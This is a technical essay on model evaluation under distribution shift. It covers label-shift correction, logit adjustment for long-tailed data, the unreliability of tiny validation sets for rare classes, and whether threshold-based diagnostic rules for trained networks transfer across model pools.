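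Researchers could test the covariance explanation on the same networks by adjusting independent and matched noise until both caused the same average loss of accuracy. If the ranking still held only under matched noise, the covariance would be responsible. If both kinds of noise then gave equally good fits, Miller and colleagues' matched noise had probably been easier for the networks.

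## Whether class imbalance can be corrected for

A change in class proportions is much easier to correct for than image corruption, which alters the images but not the proportions. If the images within each class stay the same, a practitioner can recover the error on the new data by reweighting the per-class errors to match the new proportions. This requires a reasonable estimate of the model's error on every class, but long-tailed data may contain only a handful of examples of the rarest classes.

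### Why only the weights change

The earlier relation between validation and test error under label shift comes from splitting each error by class. If $p_i$ is the share of class $i$ in the training distribution and $e_i$ the model's error on that class, the overall error is

$$R_P(f)=\sum_i p_i\,e_i .$$

Under pure label shift, the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so the distribution of a trained model's predictions within each class does too. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) state this as a lemma in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. The model's error rate $e_i$ on each class $i$ therefore stays the same, and its error on the test data is $R_Q(f)=\sum_i q_i e_i$, where $q_i$ is the share of class $i$ in the test data.

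In an invented example, 95% of the validation cases belong to a common class and 5% to a rare one.

| Model | Error on common class | Error on rare class | Validation error | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 60% | 4.9% | 31% |
| B | 5% | 20% | 5.75% | 12.5% |

Model A's validation error is 0.85 points lower than model B's, but its balanced error is 18.5 points higher. If the rare class makes up a share $r$ of the test data, the error in percent is $2+58r$ for model A and $5+15r$ for model B. These are equal at $r=3/43$, or about 7%, so a rise in the rare class's share from 5% to 8% makes model B the better choice.

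Below 7%, model A makes fewer mistakes, so balanced error would be the wrong criterion for a user who wants as few mistakes as possible. It suits users who expect the classes to appear in equal proportions, or who consider the error rate on each class equally important, whatever the class's size.

Validation error misleads in this example only because it weights the classes by outdated proportions. The validation data still contain all the error rates needed to compare the models, unlike in the earlier example of a spurious feature.

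### Known and unknown proportions

If the new class proportions $q_i$ are known, the corrected estimate is $\sum_i q_i\hat e_i$, where $\hat e_i$ is the error measured on the validation examples of class $i$. Weighting each of those examples by $q_i/p_i$, where $p_i$ is the class's proportion in the validation set, gives the same result. When the rare class rises to 30%, its examples get a weight of 6 and the common ones get 0.74. The estimated errors are then 19.4% for model A and 9.5% for model B. This is importance weighting with one weight per class instead of one per image, so the number of pixels doesn't matter.

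Lipton and colleagues consider the case where the class proportions are unknown. In their example, a pneumonia classifier was trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease, and in January it suddenly labels 5% of patients ill. The true rate differs from 5% because the classifier misses some cases and raises some false alarms. A practitioner can measure how often it makes each mistake on the validation data, then use those error rates to estimate the true rate from its predictions.

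Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of validation examples that the model assigns to class $i$ and that really belong to class $j$. Let $\mu_i$ be the share of test examples that it assigns to class $i$, which requires no labels, and let $w_j=q_j/p_j$. Then

$$\mu_i=\sum_j C_{ij}\,w_j,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat w=\hat C^{-1}\hat\mu .$$

The matrix $C$ is called the confusion matrix. Model B labels 5% of common cases and 80% of rare cases as rare. If it labels 27.5% of the test data as rare, and $r$ is the fraction of the test data that is actually rare, then $5+75r=27.5$, which gives $r=30\%$ and an estimated error of 9.5%.

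The method works only if the shift is a pure label shift, every class in the test data occurs in the training data, and the confusion matrix has an inverse. The last condition fails if the model cannot tell two classes apart or never predicts a rare class. In that case, Lipton and colleagues suggest using the model's probabilities instead of its final predictions, or merging the affected classes.

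A matrix that barely has an inverse gives poor estimates. With $n$ labelled examples, $m$ unlabelled ones and $k$ classes, Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$\lVert\hat w-w\rVert^2\le\frac{c}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2\log n}{n}+\frac{k\log m}{m}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of $C$. Even for a perfect classifier, $\sigma_{\min}$ is only as large as the share of the rarest class. That share is 10% in ordinary CIFAR-10 and about 0.4% in CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, so the factor $1/\sigma_{\min}^2$ is roughly 600 times as large. Lipton and colleagues accordingly advise anyone who can choose which examples to label to collect equal numbers from every class.

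They also suggest picking the classifier with the largest $\sigma_{\min}$ for this purpose. In the example, $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.019 for model A and 0.039 for model B, so B is the better choice by this rule even though A has the lower validation error. If the confusion matrix is known exactly, the standard error of the estimated 30% from 1,000 unlabelled test cases is 1.9 percentage points with B and 2.8 with A.

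Lipton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, changing the class proportions by resampling. As they added data, their estimates of the weights improved faster than those of an earlier kernel method, which they could not run on more than about 8,000 examples. Resampling guarantees that the label-shift assumption holds, so these experiments support the estimator but do not show how often real shifts satisfy its conditions.

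### Logit adjustment

Reweighting changes the score that a model receives. Logit adjustment changes the model's predictions, so that it makes fewer mistakes under the new proportions. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, $f_y(x)$ for each class $y$ and converts the logits into probabilities. By the form of Bayes' rule given earlier, the probability of class $y$ after a label shift is proportional to $p(y\mid x)\,q(y)/p(y)$. If all classes become equally common, $q(y)$ is constant and only $p(y\mid x)/p(y)$ matters. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, therefore replace the usual prediction with

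$$\arg\max_y\;\big[f_y(x)-\tau\log\pi_y\big],$$

where $\pi_y$ is the share of class $y$ in the training data and $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose a model gives an image an 80% probability of being in the common class and 20% of being in the rare one. With $\tau=1$, dividing by 0.95 and 0.05 gives 0.84 and 4, so the prediction changes to the rare class. The model now predicts the rare class whenever that class's original probability exceeds 5%, instead of 50%. If the test proportions are unequal, adding $\log q_y$ to each logit gives the right correction. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) describes an earlier method, LADE, that uses the test proportions in this way.

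Menon and colleagues also put the correction into the training loss. For an example of class $y$, the adjusted loss is

$$\log\Big[1+\sum_{y'\neq y}\Big(\frac{\pi_{y'}}{\pi_y}\Big)^{\tau}e^{f_{y'}(x)-f_y(x)}\Big].$$

The logit-adjusted loss requires a larger margin when the correct class is rare and the competing class is common. An older method multiplies the ordinary loss by $1/\pi_y$, where $\pi_y$ is the frequency of the correct class $y$. This weighting has little effect on a network that fits every training example, because a loss of nearly zero stays nearly zero after weighting.

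Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, point out that the adjusted loss eventually has the same problem. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, its weights keep growing during training until the fixed offsets no longer matter, and it reaches the same solution as with the ordinary loss. Menon and colleagues prove that their loss leads to the lowest balanced error, but only with unlimited data. Mor and Carmon study a fixed training set and unlimited training time, so the two results are compatible. For models trained to fit their data completely, Mor and Carmon's result favours adjusting the logits after training.

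### Comparing models after adjustment

Moving the threshold can change which model looks better. In the earlier example, suppose each model's scores are normally distributed within each class, with the same spread in both. The four error rates then determine how well each model separates the classes, and therefore how well it could do with the best threshold.

| Model | Error with 5% rare: as given | Error with 5% rare: best threshold | Balanced error: as given | Balanced error: best threshold |
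|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.9% | 4.4% | 31% | 18.4% |
| B | 5.75% | 3.1% | 12.5% | 10.7% |

Once each model has its best threshold, model B is better under both sets of proportions. Model A had the lower validation error only because its threshold suited the validation proportions better. Practitioners who can adjust the thresholds should therefore do so for every candidate before comparing them. The adjustment reduces the difference in balanced error from 18.5 points to 7.7, and the rest remains because model A separates the classes less well.

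Mor and Carmon analyse a case in which the threshold accounts for almost the entire failure. Their inputs follow a normal distribution within each class, in very many dimensions. If all classes have the same signal strength $s$ and the classifier learns no separate offset, the ordinary loss gives an error on the rare class of

$$Q\left(\frac{s\sqrt{N_y}}{\sqrt{1+N_k/N_y}}\right),$$

where $N_y$ and $N_k$ are the numbers of rare and common training examples and $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. For $s=0.4$ and 25 examples of each class, the error is 7.9%. With 2,500 common examples instead of 25, it rises to 42%. After the best logit adjustment, however, their formula reduces to $Q\big(\tfrac12 s\sqrt{N_y+N_k}\big)$, which is practically zero. The extra common examples harm the rare class without the adjustment and help it with the adjustment, because they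 make it easier to recognise what is not common.

The formula assumes that the common and rare classes are equally simple and that new rare examples come from exactly the same distribution as the old ones. Real images are less orderly than that, and few classifiers will improve this much.

### How strongly to adjust

If a model's probabilities are accurate, $\tau=1$ is the right strength. Neural networks' probabilities are often inaccurate, so Menon and colleagues suggest choosing $\tau$ by measuring calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, on held-out data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) instead replaces the class counts in the correction with the class proportions implicit in a trained model's predictions, which it finds by averaging those predictions. This improved the accuracy of 12 existing models on two large long-tailed datasets by 0.22 to 1.67 points.

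Practitioners can also overcorrect for class imbalance. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) compares logit adjustment with balanced sampling, which shows the network each class equally often during training. The comparison uses CIFAR-100-LT, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10-LT, at an imbalance ratio of 100. The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set.

| Correction | All classes | Common classes | Medium classes | Rare classes |
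|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling | 45.8% | 64.3% | 49.7% | 18.2% |
| Logit adjustment | 47.2% | 62.4% | 48.8% | 26.1% |
| Both | 45.0% | 48.7% | 51.0% | 31.4% |

Using both corrections gives the best accuracy on rare classes and the worst overall, probably because they correct for the same imbalance twice. In the example with 95% common cases, a model corrected twice would predict the rare class whenever it had originally given that class a probability above about 0.3%. Accuracy on rare classes alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a correction works.

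The best setting could also depend on whether the user cares about the worst class or the average class. Mor and Carmon varied the strength of several corrections and plotted both worst-class error and balanced error, which averages over classes. On simulated data, the settings that were best for the worst class also gave low balanced error, so a practitioner would not need to tune for each separately. They found less support for their theory when they fine-tuned CLIP on imbalanced subsets of CIFAR-10. They compared the usual offsets, proportional to the logarithm of the class size, with offsets proportional to the class size. The second kind, which their theory recommends, did slightly better with ten classes but worse on the two subsets with fewer classes.

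These curves show test error at every setting, so they show how well a correction could work with the best setting. But a practitioner would have to find that setting using validation data.

### Changes within a class

All of these corrections assume that the inputs within each class stay the same. Suppose the rare class rises to 30% of the test data and its images also become harder, so that model B's error on them rises from 20% to 50%. The true error is then $0.7\times5+0.3\times50=18.5\%$. Correcting the validation error with the exact new proportions would still give an estimate of 9.5%.

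Estimating the class proportions makes this worse. Model B now labels only $0.7\times5+0.3\times50=18.5\%$ of the test cases as rare. Correcting this figure with the validation confusion matrix gives an estimated rare share of 18%, which lowers the estimated error to 7.7%. Missing more rare cases therefore reduces both the estimated share of the rare class and the model's estimated error.

In the earlier blood marker example, importance weighting gave an error of 17%, which is correct only under input shift, while the confusion matrix gives 28%, which is correct only under label shift. Lipton and colleagues argue that label shift is the more plausible assumption when the class causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. They also propose checking the assumption by reweighting the validation data by class, after which its inputs should resemble the test inputs. A clear difference shows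 that the assumption is wrong, though a small test sample may not reveal it.

*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions the assumption for rare classes, because a few training images represent so little of the variety in the test data. Strictly speaking, this is a problem of sample size, since five photographs of a rare snake may come from the right distribution and still show only one habitat. In practice the effect is similar to that of a distribution shift. The model can do much worse on new images of the class than on those it has seen, and changing the class weights adds no information about what the new images look like.

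### How few examples mislead

If a model's true error on a class is $e$ and the validation set has $n$ examples of that class, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{e(1-e)/n}$. With five examples and a true error of 40%, the standard error is about 22 percentage points, and the model has an 8% chance of getting all five right and appearing perfect on that class.

Such small numbers are realistic. The smallest class in CIFAR-100-LT has five training images, according to *Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning* (2025). The dataset in *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) has 6,472 images of the most common species and five of the rarest. Holding out a fifth of each class for validation would leave only one validation image for the smallest class in either dataset.

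Reweighting a rare class also magnifies the noise in its estimated error rate. If the class makes up 5% of the validation set, an error of 22 percentage points in that estimate changes plain validation error by 1.1 points, but changes balanced error by 11 points when there are two classes. Balanced error therefore uses the right class proportions but is noisier than plain validation error.

Balanced error can still be the better choice. Suppose the errors of models A and B on the common class are known precisely and the models make independent mistakes on the rare class. Choosing by balanced error would then wrongly favour model A 35% of the time with two rare examples, 14% with five, and less than 1% with 20. Choosing by plain validation error would nearly always favour model A. Estimating an error rate takes many more examples than choosing between two very different models. A standard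 error of 5 percentage points at a true error of 40% requires 96 examples. If the class makes up 0.4% of the data, collecting them at random means labelling about 24,000 images.

### Evidence from validation groups of two

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested methods for correcting image classifiers in conditions close to this limit. They divided each dataset into four groups by combining two classes with an irrelevant feature. For example, where the class was hair colour and the irrelevant feature was gender, blond men formed one group. Except in one medical dataset, they used 800 training and 200 validation images, with only eight training images and two validation images from each small group. The test sets were much larger.

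These are groups within classes, so the study does not test class imbalance directly, but the arithmetic of averaging is the same. The table compares plain validation accuracy with accuracy averaged over the four groups, for networks before any correction. Only one group is rare in the "one small group" version, while two are rare in the other versions.

| Data | Plain validation accuracy | Group-averaged validation accuracy | Group-averaged test accuracy |
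|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial squares | 97.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Smiling faces | 94.0% | 48.0% | 51.3% |
| Hair colour | 92.0% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Hair colour, one small group | 89.0% | 79.2% | 76.2% |
| Camelyon17 | 99.0% | 75.0% | 55.3% |

Plain accuracy exceeded group-averaged test accuracy by 13 to 46 points on the eight datasets with groups of two. Group-averaged validation accuracy was within 3.3 points of the group-averaged test accuracy on seven of them, which is surprisingly close for such small groups. One reason is that several networks got nearly every image in the small groups wrong, and an error rate close to 100% varies little from sample to sample.

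The average across groups can fail, as it did on Camelyon17. The network made only two mistakes on 200 validation images, both in the same small group. It classified the two images in the other small group correctly, which raised the average to 75%, almost 20 points above the result on the test data.

Using the same few images to choose settings caused more trouble. One correction method removes the irrelevant feature from the network's internal representation at a chosen layer. When Delzer and Bender applied it to hair colour with one small group, layer 1 gave the highest average accuracy on the validation groups, but layer 6 gave the highest test accuracy. For the artificial squares, layer 1 gave the highest accuracy on both. Two examples can apparently be enough when the images in a group are very similar, but two photographs cannot represent the many ways blond men vary.

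Another result suggests that selection was unstable. On the artificial squares, one method reached a test accuracy of 79.6% with the true group labels and 86.8% with automatically generated labels, although the two sets differed for only three of the 1,000 images. Delzer and Bender plausibly attribute such fluctuations to the tiny validation groups, but they did not repeat the selection with a larger validation set, and the labels also affected training. They add that earlier studies often validated such methods with plenty of minority examples, which made the methods look more practical than they are.

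### Threshold tuning on 45 tasks

Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, studied how much tuning the decision threshold helps classifiers when one of two classes is rare, using 45 tasks and four types of model. Musayev chose each threshold to maximise the F1 score on validation data, then compared it with the usual threshold of 0.5 on separate test data. The tuned threshold raised F1 by 0.059 on average. It raised F1 in 138 of 180 combinations of task and model and lowered it in 31.

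| Common examples per rare example | Average gain in F1 |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | −0.009 |
| 5 to 15 | 0.045 |
| 15 to 40 | 0.120 |
| 40 to 100 | 0.100 |
| More than 100 | 0.045 |

Musayev suggests that the gain falls at extreme ratios because the validation set contains too few rare examples to find a good threshold. Musayev does not test this directly, and 30 of the 45 tasks are synthetic. Another dataset, of credit-card transactions, also fits the explanation poorly. It has 577 legitimate transactions for every fraud but is large enough that each validation set contained about 79 frauds. Three of the four model types gained about as much there as across the 45 tasks, but random forests gained nothing.

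The number of rare examples probably matters more than their ratio to common ones. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) found this by comparing 14 fault detectors on simulated data. With fewer than 20 faulty examples, methods that do not use labels did best. Methods that learn from labels improved greatly at around 30 to 50 faulty examples. Adding more healthy examples made little difference in most cases.

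In Musayev's study, a model's calibration error on the validation data did not predict how much it would gain from a new threshold (the correlation was −0.087). Even a perfectly calibrated model can gain a lot, because the threshold that maximises F1 is generally not 0.5. It is half the highest F1 the model can reach, so a model whose best F1 is 0.6 should use a threshold of 0.3. The result is therefore only weak evidence against choosing $\tau$ by calibration when logit adjustment is used to reduce balanced error.

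Musayev's validation and test data also have the same class proportions. The study shows that the default threshold is often a poor choice for imbalanced data and that validation data usually help find a better one. It does not show how well that threshold would work if the proportions changed.

### Balanced validation sets in long-tailed research

Many experiments on long-tailed data avoid the shortage of rare validation examples by using a balanced validation set. In *AlignedHPO* (Karpukhin and Savchenko, 2026), for example, the training data of CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT have an imbalance ratio of 100, but the validation sets are balanced. The method uses these validation sets to adjust the weight of each class and a second setting during training. Test accuracy rose from 71.33% to as much as 74.79% on CIFAR-10-LT and from 39.92% to as much as 42.00% on CIFAR-100-LT.

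A practitioner with only long-tailed data could not repeat this procedure. A balanced validation set with 100 images per class would contain twice as many images of the smallest class as the CIFAR-10-LT training set. Someone who had those images might do better to train on some of them. The reported gains therefore come from tuning with good information about every class, and they may be much larger than the gains from tuning with only a few examples of the rare classes.

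### Measuring how much the correction recovers

Researchers could measure the value of a correction by the share of avoidable error that it removes. If $f_0$ is the model with the lowest plain validation error, $f_c$ the model chosen after correction and $f^\star$ the oracle's choice, this share is

$$\frac{R_Q(f_0)-R_Q(f_c)}{R_Q(f_0)-R_Q(f^\star)} .$$

Under the earlier assumptions, choosing between models A and B by balanced error would recover an average of 86% on balanced test data with five validation examples from the rare class, and 65% with two.

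Researchers could train one pool of models on long-tailed data and draw many validation sets from the same distribution, with 2, 5, 20 or 100 images of the rarest class. They would select models by plain error, by balanced error, and by balanced error after logit adjustment, choosing $\tau$ on the same validation set, and then repeat the selection with a large balanced validation set. Comparing the models selected with the small and large sets would show how much the shortage of rare examples harms selection. For comparison, they could also add the extra rare images to the training data instead of using them for validation.

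Testing whether reweighting can correct for class imbalance would require two kinds of test set with new class proportions, one resampled from the original test images and one collected later or elsewhere. Reweighting should work on the first if the validation set is large enough, because only the proportions differ. If reweighting with the same validation set and the correct proportions removed much less of the gap between validation and test error on the second, the images within the classes must have changed as well.

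## Whether diagnostic rules carry over to a new pool of models

A diagnostic rule is a classifier whose examples are trained networks and whose inputs are measurements of them, so it too can be affected by distribution shift. If someone fits a rule to one pool of networks and applies it to a pool with much higher errors, its thresholds may no longer separate the networks, even if their errors still contain the information needed to separate them. MD tree did better than a rule based on validation error in three tests of this kind, but none of them shows whether validation error lacked that information or the threshold was in the wrong place.

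### A threshold outside the range of the new pool

In an invented example, a rule uses validation error to decide whether a network's batch size was too small or too large.

| Pool | Errors of networks with too small a batch | Errors of networks with too large a batch |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8%, 11%, 13% | 17%, 20%, 24% |
| Second | 27%, 30%, 32% | 36%, 39%, 43% |

In the first pool, an error threshold of 15% perfectly separates the networks whose batches were too large from the rest. Every network in the second pool has an error above 25%, so the same rule classifies all six batches as too large, which is correct for three of them. The errors in the second pool are those in the first plus 19 points, so a threshold of 34% would classify all six networks correctly.

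A rule that gives every network the same answer is right only for the networks that answer fits. If five of the six batches in the second pool were too large, the 15% rule would score 83%, and if only one were, it would score 17%. Its accuracy would then depend on the mix of networks in the pool and would be no evidence about validation error.

### MD tree's three added tests

Zhou and colleagues tested MD tree and its baselines on three more pools of models, asking only whether the batch size was too small or too large. For all three, they fitted the thresholds to ResNet-18 networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 data with correct labels.

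| Test | Networks to diagnose | Test data that determined the correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images | ResNet-18 networks from the pool with 10% wrong training labels | CIFAR-10-C |
| Long-tailed training data | ResNet-18 networks trained for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 10, with 7 widths and 8 batch sizes | Standard CIFAR-10 test set, with equal classes |
| Another architecture | Small Vision Transformers (ViT-tiny) trained for 150 epochs on CIFAR-10, with 7 embedding sizes and 8 batch sizes | Standard CIFAR-10 test set |

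MD tree was consistently more accurate than the trees based on validation features or known training settings. Zhou and colleagues plot these results as curves but don't state the accuracies. In the conference version, the vertical axis for the transformer test extends down to 20%, which suggests that at least one baseline did much worse than guessing. A rule that gives every network the same answer can do that badly if the answer is wrong for most of them.

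The last two tests are also small, with 56 configurations each and three random seeds per configuration. If the best batch size for each width is excluded, as in the main experiment, 49 configurations remain. An accuracy of 80% would then have a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, so small differences between the trees could easily be due to chance.

### Which data the validation errors come from

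In the corruption test, "validation error" means something different in each pool. Zhou and colleagues computed it on clean CIFAR-10 test images for the networks that supplied the thresholds, but on CIFAR-10-C for the networks to be diagnosed. The validation tree therefore applied thresholds for clean errors to errors on corrupted images. The test shows a threshold failing on a new range of errors, but not clean validation error failing, because the tree never received the clean errors of the networks it diagnosed.

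Corrupting the test images does not affect MD tree's measurements, which are made on the training data. With the same thresholds, it therefore gives each network the same diagnosis as in the main experiment. Only the correct diagnoses can change, because Zhou and colleagues reassigned them using accuracy on corrupted images. A validation tree that used errors on clean data would also repeat its earlier diagnoses.

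If corruption changes the correct answer for 5% of the networks, a tree whose answers stay the same gains or loses at most 5 points of accuracy. In the main experiment, with 96 training configurations, MD tree was right in 87.7% of cases and the validation tree in 72.8%. On the corruption test, the same MD tree would score between 82.7% and 92.7%, and the same validation tree between 67.8% and 77.8%. The validation tree would still be less accurate, but corruption wouldn't be the main reason.

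Zhou and colleagues do observe that networks generally have similar failure sources on clean and corrupted images, and relate this to the line that Miller and colleagues found. The definition of room for improvement explains the connection. Let $\mathcal E_0$ be the network's current error, $\mathcal E_-$ the lowest error it could reach with its current batch size or a smaller one, and $\mathcal E_+$ the lowest with its current batch size or a larger one. Then

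$$\mathrm{RFI}(m_t^{\uparrow})-\mathrm{RFI}(m_t^{\downarrow})=(\mathcal E_0-\mathcal E_-)-(\mathcal E_0-\mathcal E_+)=\mathcal E_+-\mathcal E_- .$$

The current error cancels, so the correct diagnosis depends only on whether the best smaller batch size or the best larger one gives the lower error. If corruption raises every network's error without changing their ranking, no diagnosis changes. Fog should therefore change few diagnoses, and independent Gaussian noise should change more.

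The observation comes from comparing two plots. One shows networks trained with correct labels and scored on clean images, and the other shows networks trained with some wrong labels and scored on corrupted images. A more direct test would be to score the same networks on both clean and corrupted images and count how many change their failure source under each corruption.

In the long-tailed test, the validation tree already used the balanced errors that corrections for class proportions try to recover. The problem was again the range of errors, since most of the long-tailed networks had errors above 25%, while most of the networks used to fit the thresholds had errors below that.

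Class imbalance probably explains only part of this difference. Cui and colleagues' 32-layer network had a balanced error of only 13.61% at the same imbalance ratio. Zhou and colleagues trained their long-tailed networks for 50 epochs and included very narrow ones, both of which can raise the error. A pool of wide, fully trained networks might have stayed much closer to the original thresholds.

The transformer test is the clearest case of a mismatch between pools because the images don't change. Transformers trained from scratch on a small dataset tend to have high training and validation errors, which put this pool far from the ResNets. MD tree's measurements also shifted. Every transformer had a training error above 0.38% and a connectivity score of −4.38 or lower, so the first two thresholds did not distinguish between them. Only the sharpness threshold, at 6.06 on the tree's scale, separated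 the networks.

The good result on transformers therefore supports one sharpness threshold rather than the whole tree. The connectivity threshold may have become useless because MD tree's connectivity score partly reflects the training error, so two transformers with high training errors can count as poorly connected even if no barrier separates them.

### From small networks to large ones

A learning pool can also be too narrow to determine a threshold. Zhou and colleagues examined this by fitting MD tree only to small networks, or to networks trained on little data, and then using it to diagnose the full pool with wrong labels. That pool includes networks with up to 44.66 million parameters. The earlier abstract, *Why do landscape diagnostics matter?*, proposed carrying tuning decisions from small datasets to large ones in this way.

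| Networks used to fit the thresholds | Question | Accuracy on the full pool |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 0.01 million parameters | Batch size | 82.56% |
| Largest limit before networks of 0.10 million parameters join | Batch size | 82.82% |
| Up to 0.10 million parameters | Batch size | 91.28% |
| Trained on at most 5,000 images | Batch size | 75.90% |
| Trained on at most 5,000 images | Model size or batch size | 78.17% |

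The jump from 82.82% to 91.28% means about 130 more of the 1,560 configurations received a correct diagnosis. The number of parameters grows roughly with the square of a network's width, so 0.10 million corresponds to a width of 6, the fourth-narrowest of the 13 widths. Adding this width to the three narrower ones produced the whole jump.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the jump to the range of the measurements. Very small networks consistently had negative connectivity scores, so the tree had no examples of well-connected networks. If all the small networks scored below −6, for example, connectivity thresholds of −5 and −1 would give the same diagnoses in the learning pool, and the labels there could not show which was better. But a wider network that scored −3 would count as well connected under the first threshold and poorly connected under the second.

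This explanation fits the results, but it was not tested separately. Including the new width also added more examples, and their larger size could have helped in other ways. Researchers could check this by adding the same number of configurations while keeping all the connectivity scores negative. If accuracy stayed near 83%, the range would be responsible.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a rule for extremely large networks can be learned from medium-sized ones. Their results support this up to 44.66 million parameters, within one architecture and one image dataset. Schürholt and colleagues give a reason for caution beyond those conditions, since they find that the exact layout of the phases changes with architecture and task. Transformers show a sharp transition that ResNets do not. Gradually reducing the learning rate also enlarged the well-trained region for ResNets and shrank the underfitted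 one.

### Whether ranks or a few labels could rescue the validation rule

One possible remedy is to replace each validation error with its rank in the pool. In the invented example, calling the three networks with the lowest errors "too small" and the other three "too large" gives the right answer in both pools. Subtracting the pool's average error from each network's error would work equally well here. Zhou and colleagues included neither version in their comparison.

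Both remedies assume that the pools contain similar proportions of each failure source. If only one network in the second pool was trained with too small a batch size, splitting the pool in half by rank would misdiagnose two of the six. Someone with a single network also has nothing to rank it against.

Even when the pools match, validation error often rises on both sides of the best batch size, so a network with an error of 28% may have a batch that is too small or too large. Rescaling cannot distinguish between two networks with the same error. The validation tree also has the training error and both losses, which may resolve some of these cases, but Zhou and colleagues found complicated boundaries between the failure sources even in the pool used for fitting. Rescaling would probably stop the tree from giving every network the same answer without making it as accurate as MD tree.

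Results from another kind of learned rule suggest that rankings can carry over to a new pool of models. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 small image networks on four datasets and learned to predict a network's accuracy from simple statistics of its parameters. Predictors applied to networks trained on another dataset often got the level of accuracy wrong, partly because most networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits exceeded 60% accuracy, while the best trained on grey CIFAR-10 images reached only about 55%.

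The predictors still ranked these unfamiliar networks fairly well. Kendall's coefficient was between 0.60 and 0.80, meaning that they put 80 to 90% of pairs in the correct order. It was between 0.85 and 0.93 for networks trained on the same dataset as those the predictor had learned from. Rescaling could therefore have recovered much of the lost accuracy in that setting.

The ranking was also weaker when the architecture changed. For ResNets of three widths, the predictions of a model trained on the small networks had correlation coefficients of 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 with test accuracy. Ranking the same ResNets by training accuracy, which requires no learned predictor, gave 0.83, 0.77 and 0.64. Unterthiner and colleagues also predicted how accurate a network was, not what had gone wrong in its training. Their results therefore make a rescaled validation rule worth testing but don't show that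 it would work.

Labelling a few networks from the new pool would be a more direct remedy, because the labels can show where the threshold should be. *Learn on Source, Refine on Target* (Segev, Harel and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that keeps the structure of existing decision trees and adjusts only their thresholds, using a sample from the new setting. The paper reports good results on a range of ordinary prediction problems, though not on pools of neural networks. In the invented example, labels for the networks with errors of 30% and 39% would be enough, because a threshold halfway between them, at 34.5%, diagnoses all six networks correctly.

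Labelling a network takes more computation than this example suggests, because each label requires training the same network with other batch sizes. In the long-tailed pool, training one width with all eight batch sizes would provide seven labelled examples, one for each batch size except the best. The developer would then know the best batch size for that width without any rule, so the refitted threshold would be useful only for the other widths.

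MD tree could benefit from the same labels. Its accuracy was lower on the question of model size or batch size, peaking at 79.56%, and Zhou and colleagues suggest fitting it further on the new pool as future work. A fair comparison would therefore give both trees the same labelled networks.

### Trends that reverse between subgroups

Neither ranks nor a new threshold will help if the relation between a measurement and performance changes direction. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found such reversals among about 150 image networks from a competition to predict how well networks do on new data. The organisers had divided the networks into subgroups. The networks in each subgroup had the same depth and differed mainly in training settings such as batch size and weight decay.

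Martin and Mahoney compared two measurements that need no data, only a network's weights. For each layer with weight matrix $W$, they computed the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $W^\top W$. The "scale" measurement is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, averaged over the layers. The "shape" measurement is the average exponent $\alpha$ in the fit

$$\rho(\lambda)\sim\lambda^{-\alpha},$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the larger eigenvalues. A smaller $\alpha$ means that large eigenvalues are relatively more common. According to the theory that Martin and Mahoney favour, a smaller $\alpha$ should go with a better network. Traditional theory instead associates a smaller scale with better performance on new data.

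The table gives Kendall's coefficient with test accuracy for the networks trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Subgroup | Shape and test accuracy | Scale and test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 layers | −0.25 | 0.36 |
| 10 layers, three batch sizes | −0.67 | 0.60 |
| 10 layers, one batch size | −0.87 | 0.47 |
| 13 layers | −0.74 | 0.01 |
| Direction when all subgroups are combined | Positive | Negative |

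In every subgroup, the more accurate networks tended to have a smaller $\alpha$, but this trend reversed when Martin and Mahoney combined the subgroups. The trend for scale also reversed, although it was practically absent among the 13-layer networks. Such a reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. Among the competition's CIFAR-10 networks, however, the combined trends had the same direction as those within subgroups.

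In an invented example, two shallow networks have $\alpha$ values of 3.0 and 3.5 and accuracies of 90% and 88%. Two deep networks have values of 4.0 and 4.5 and accuracies of 95% and 93%. At each depth, the network with the smaller $\alpha$ is more accurate, but the deep networks have both larger values and higher accuracies than the shallow ones. Someone who picked the smallest $\alpha$ from all four would get 90% accuracy instead of 95%. Someone who concluded from the combined pool that a larger $\alpha$ is better would choose the worse network at each depth.

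If a pool mixes depths, ranking networks within each depth solves this problem, but a practitioner has to know to group by depth rather than rank the whole pool together. MD tree's split on connectivity deals with a similar reversal, but the tree has no split for depth, and its main pools contain networks of only one depth.

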